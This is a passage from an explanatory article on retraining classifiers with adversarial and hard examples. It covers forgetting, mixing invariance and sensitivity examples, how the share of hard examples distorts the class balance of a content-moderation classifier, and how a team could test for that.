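| Standard, then both kinds together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Keeping the original labels was harmful. If an altered 3 looks like an 8, training the network to answer "3" teaches it to ignore the strokes that changed the digit. Using human labels avoided this and raised accuracy on invariance examples from 57.9% to 67.0%. But accuracy on sensitivity examples still fell from 88.9% to 52.1%, even though the labels were correct.

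The cause is forgetting. A network uses the same weights for every input, and retraining adjusts them to reduce the loss on the current examples. While the network trained only on invariance examples, new mistakes on attacked digits did not increase the loss, so it could lose its earlier robustness.

Mixing both kinds of example prevents most of this, because each adjustment then has to suit both. In the last row, every round of training used 1,000 freshly attacked digits and the same 500 invariance examples. The network scored 79.0% on sensitivity examples and 71.0% on invariance examples. But this run started from the standard network instead of the adversarially trained one, so the improvement isn't due to mixing alone.

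The standard network, which was trained without altered digits, got 80.0% of the invariance examples right, more than any retrained version. The figures in the table imply that the mixed version has the highest overall accuracy only if between 43% and 90% of the attacks are invariance examples. Below that range the adversarially trained network does better, and above it the standard one does.

With 100 test images, an accuracy of 71% has a 95% interval from about 61% to 79%, so several of the differences on invariance examples could be due to chance. Accuracy also fluctuated during training. The mixed version reached 87% and 76% at one point, but the researchers identified that point from the test results, so the high scores were probably luck. When they retrained the standard network with starting labels, its final accuracy on ordinary digits was 7.9%, worse than guessing. Wrong labels on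 some of 500 digits seem unlikely to have caused this, so the retraining itself may have been unstable.

Rauter and colleagues tried only one training ratio, two attacked digits to one invariance example, so the best ratio is unknown even for this network. A larger network that reads text might forget less or need a different mix. Mixing also didn't help in every setting. When Ferrao and colleagues combined both kinds of DPO pair, the average F1 was 0.794, lower than their selected results for either kind alone.

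### The share of hard examples

Adding ordinary examples prevents forgetting only if there are enough of them, because hard examples usually have a different class balance. Suppose 2% of a platform's messages are harmful, and half of the hard examples are, since the team chose them for having probabilities near 0.5. Adding the hard examples to 10,000 ordinary ones makes harmful messages look more common than they are:

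| Hard examples added | Harmful share of training data | Probability given to a message that should get 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 26% | 0.66 |
| Hard examples only | 50% | 0.84 |

The last column is the correct odds multiplied by the increase in the odds of harm in the training data. With 10,000 hard examples, the odds of harm rise from 2/98 to 26/74, a factor of about 17. The classifier gives a message with correct odds of 1/9 odds of about 1.9, and blocks it. This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that the classifier can't tell hard messages from ordinary ones. If it can, it may learn a separate rate of harm for each.

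Even a small increase in the false alarm rate matters on ordinary traffic. If 2% of a million messages are harmful, raising the rate from 1% to 2% blocks another 9,800 harmless messages. If 1,000 of the harmful messages are disguised and retraining raises the share of these that the classifier catches from 20% to 60%, it catches 400 more.

A team can correct the class balance by weighting the loss. With equal numbers of hard and ordinary examples, it would multiply the loss on harmful examples by 0.02/0.26, or about 0.08, and the loss on harmless ones by 0.98/0.74, or about 1.3. But 5,000 of the 5,200 harmful examples would still be hard ones, so the classifier would learn about harm mostly from disguised violations.

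Something like this may have happened with AIMS, where training used only hard prompts. Fine-tuning lowered F1 on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark from 0.761 to 0.728 for Llama and from 0.793 to 0.761 for Gemma, even though both models' averages rose. A difference between the two safety policies could also explain the drop. F1 can't show whether the models missed more violations or raised more false alarms, because swapping precision and recall leaves the score unchanged. The fine-tuned Llama's errors were 69% missed violations on WildGuardTest but 52% false alarms on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations.

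To find a safe share of hard examples, a team can train several versions of the classifier on the same ordinary examples and vary only the number of hard ones, so that they make up perhaps 0%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the data. Two more versions help explain any damage. One replaces the hard examples with ordinary ones in the same class proportions. If it raises just as many false alarms, the cause is class balance. The other keeps the hard examples but gives them their old labels, which isolates the effect of relabelling. The team should train every version for the same number of steps and repeat each run several times.

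When testing the versions on new hard inputs and ordinary traffic, the team should count missed violations and false alarms separately. It also helps to set each version's threshold so that all of them raise false alarms on the same share of ordinary messages. A version that only overestimates how common harm is will then do as well as the others, while one that has learned the wrong rule will still miss more ordinary violations. The team needs a large sample of ordinary traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 1% to 1.5%, it needs about 7,700 harmless messages per version, or somewhat fewer if all the versions classify the same messages.
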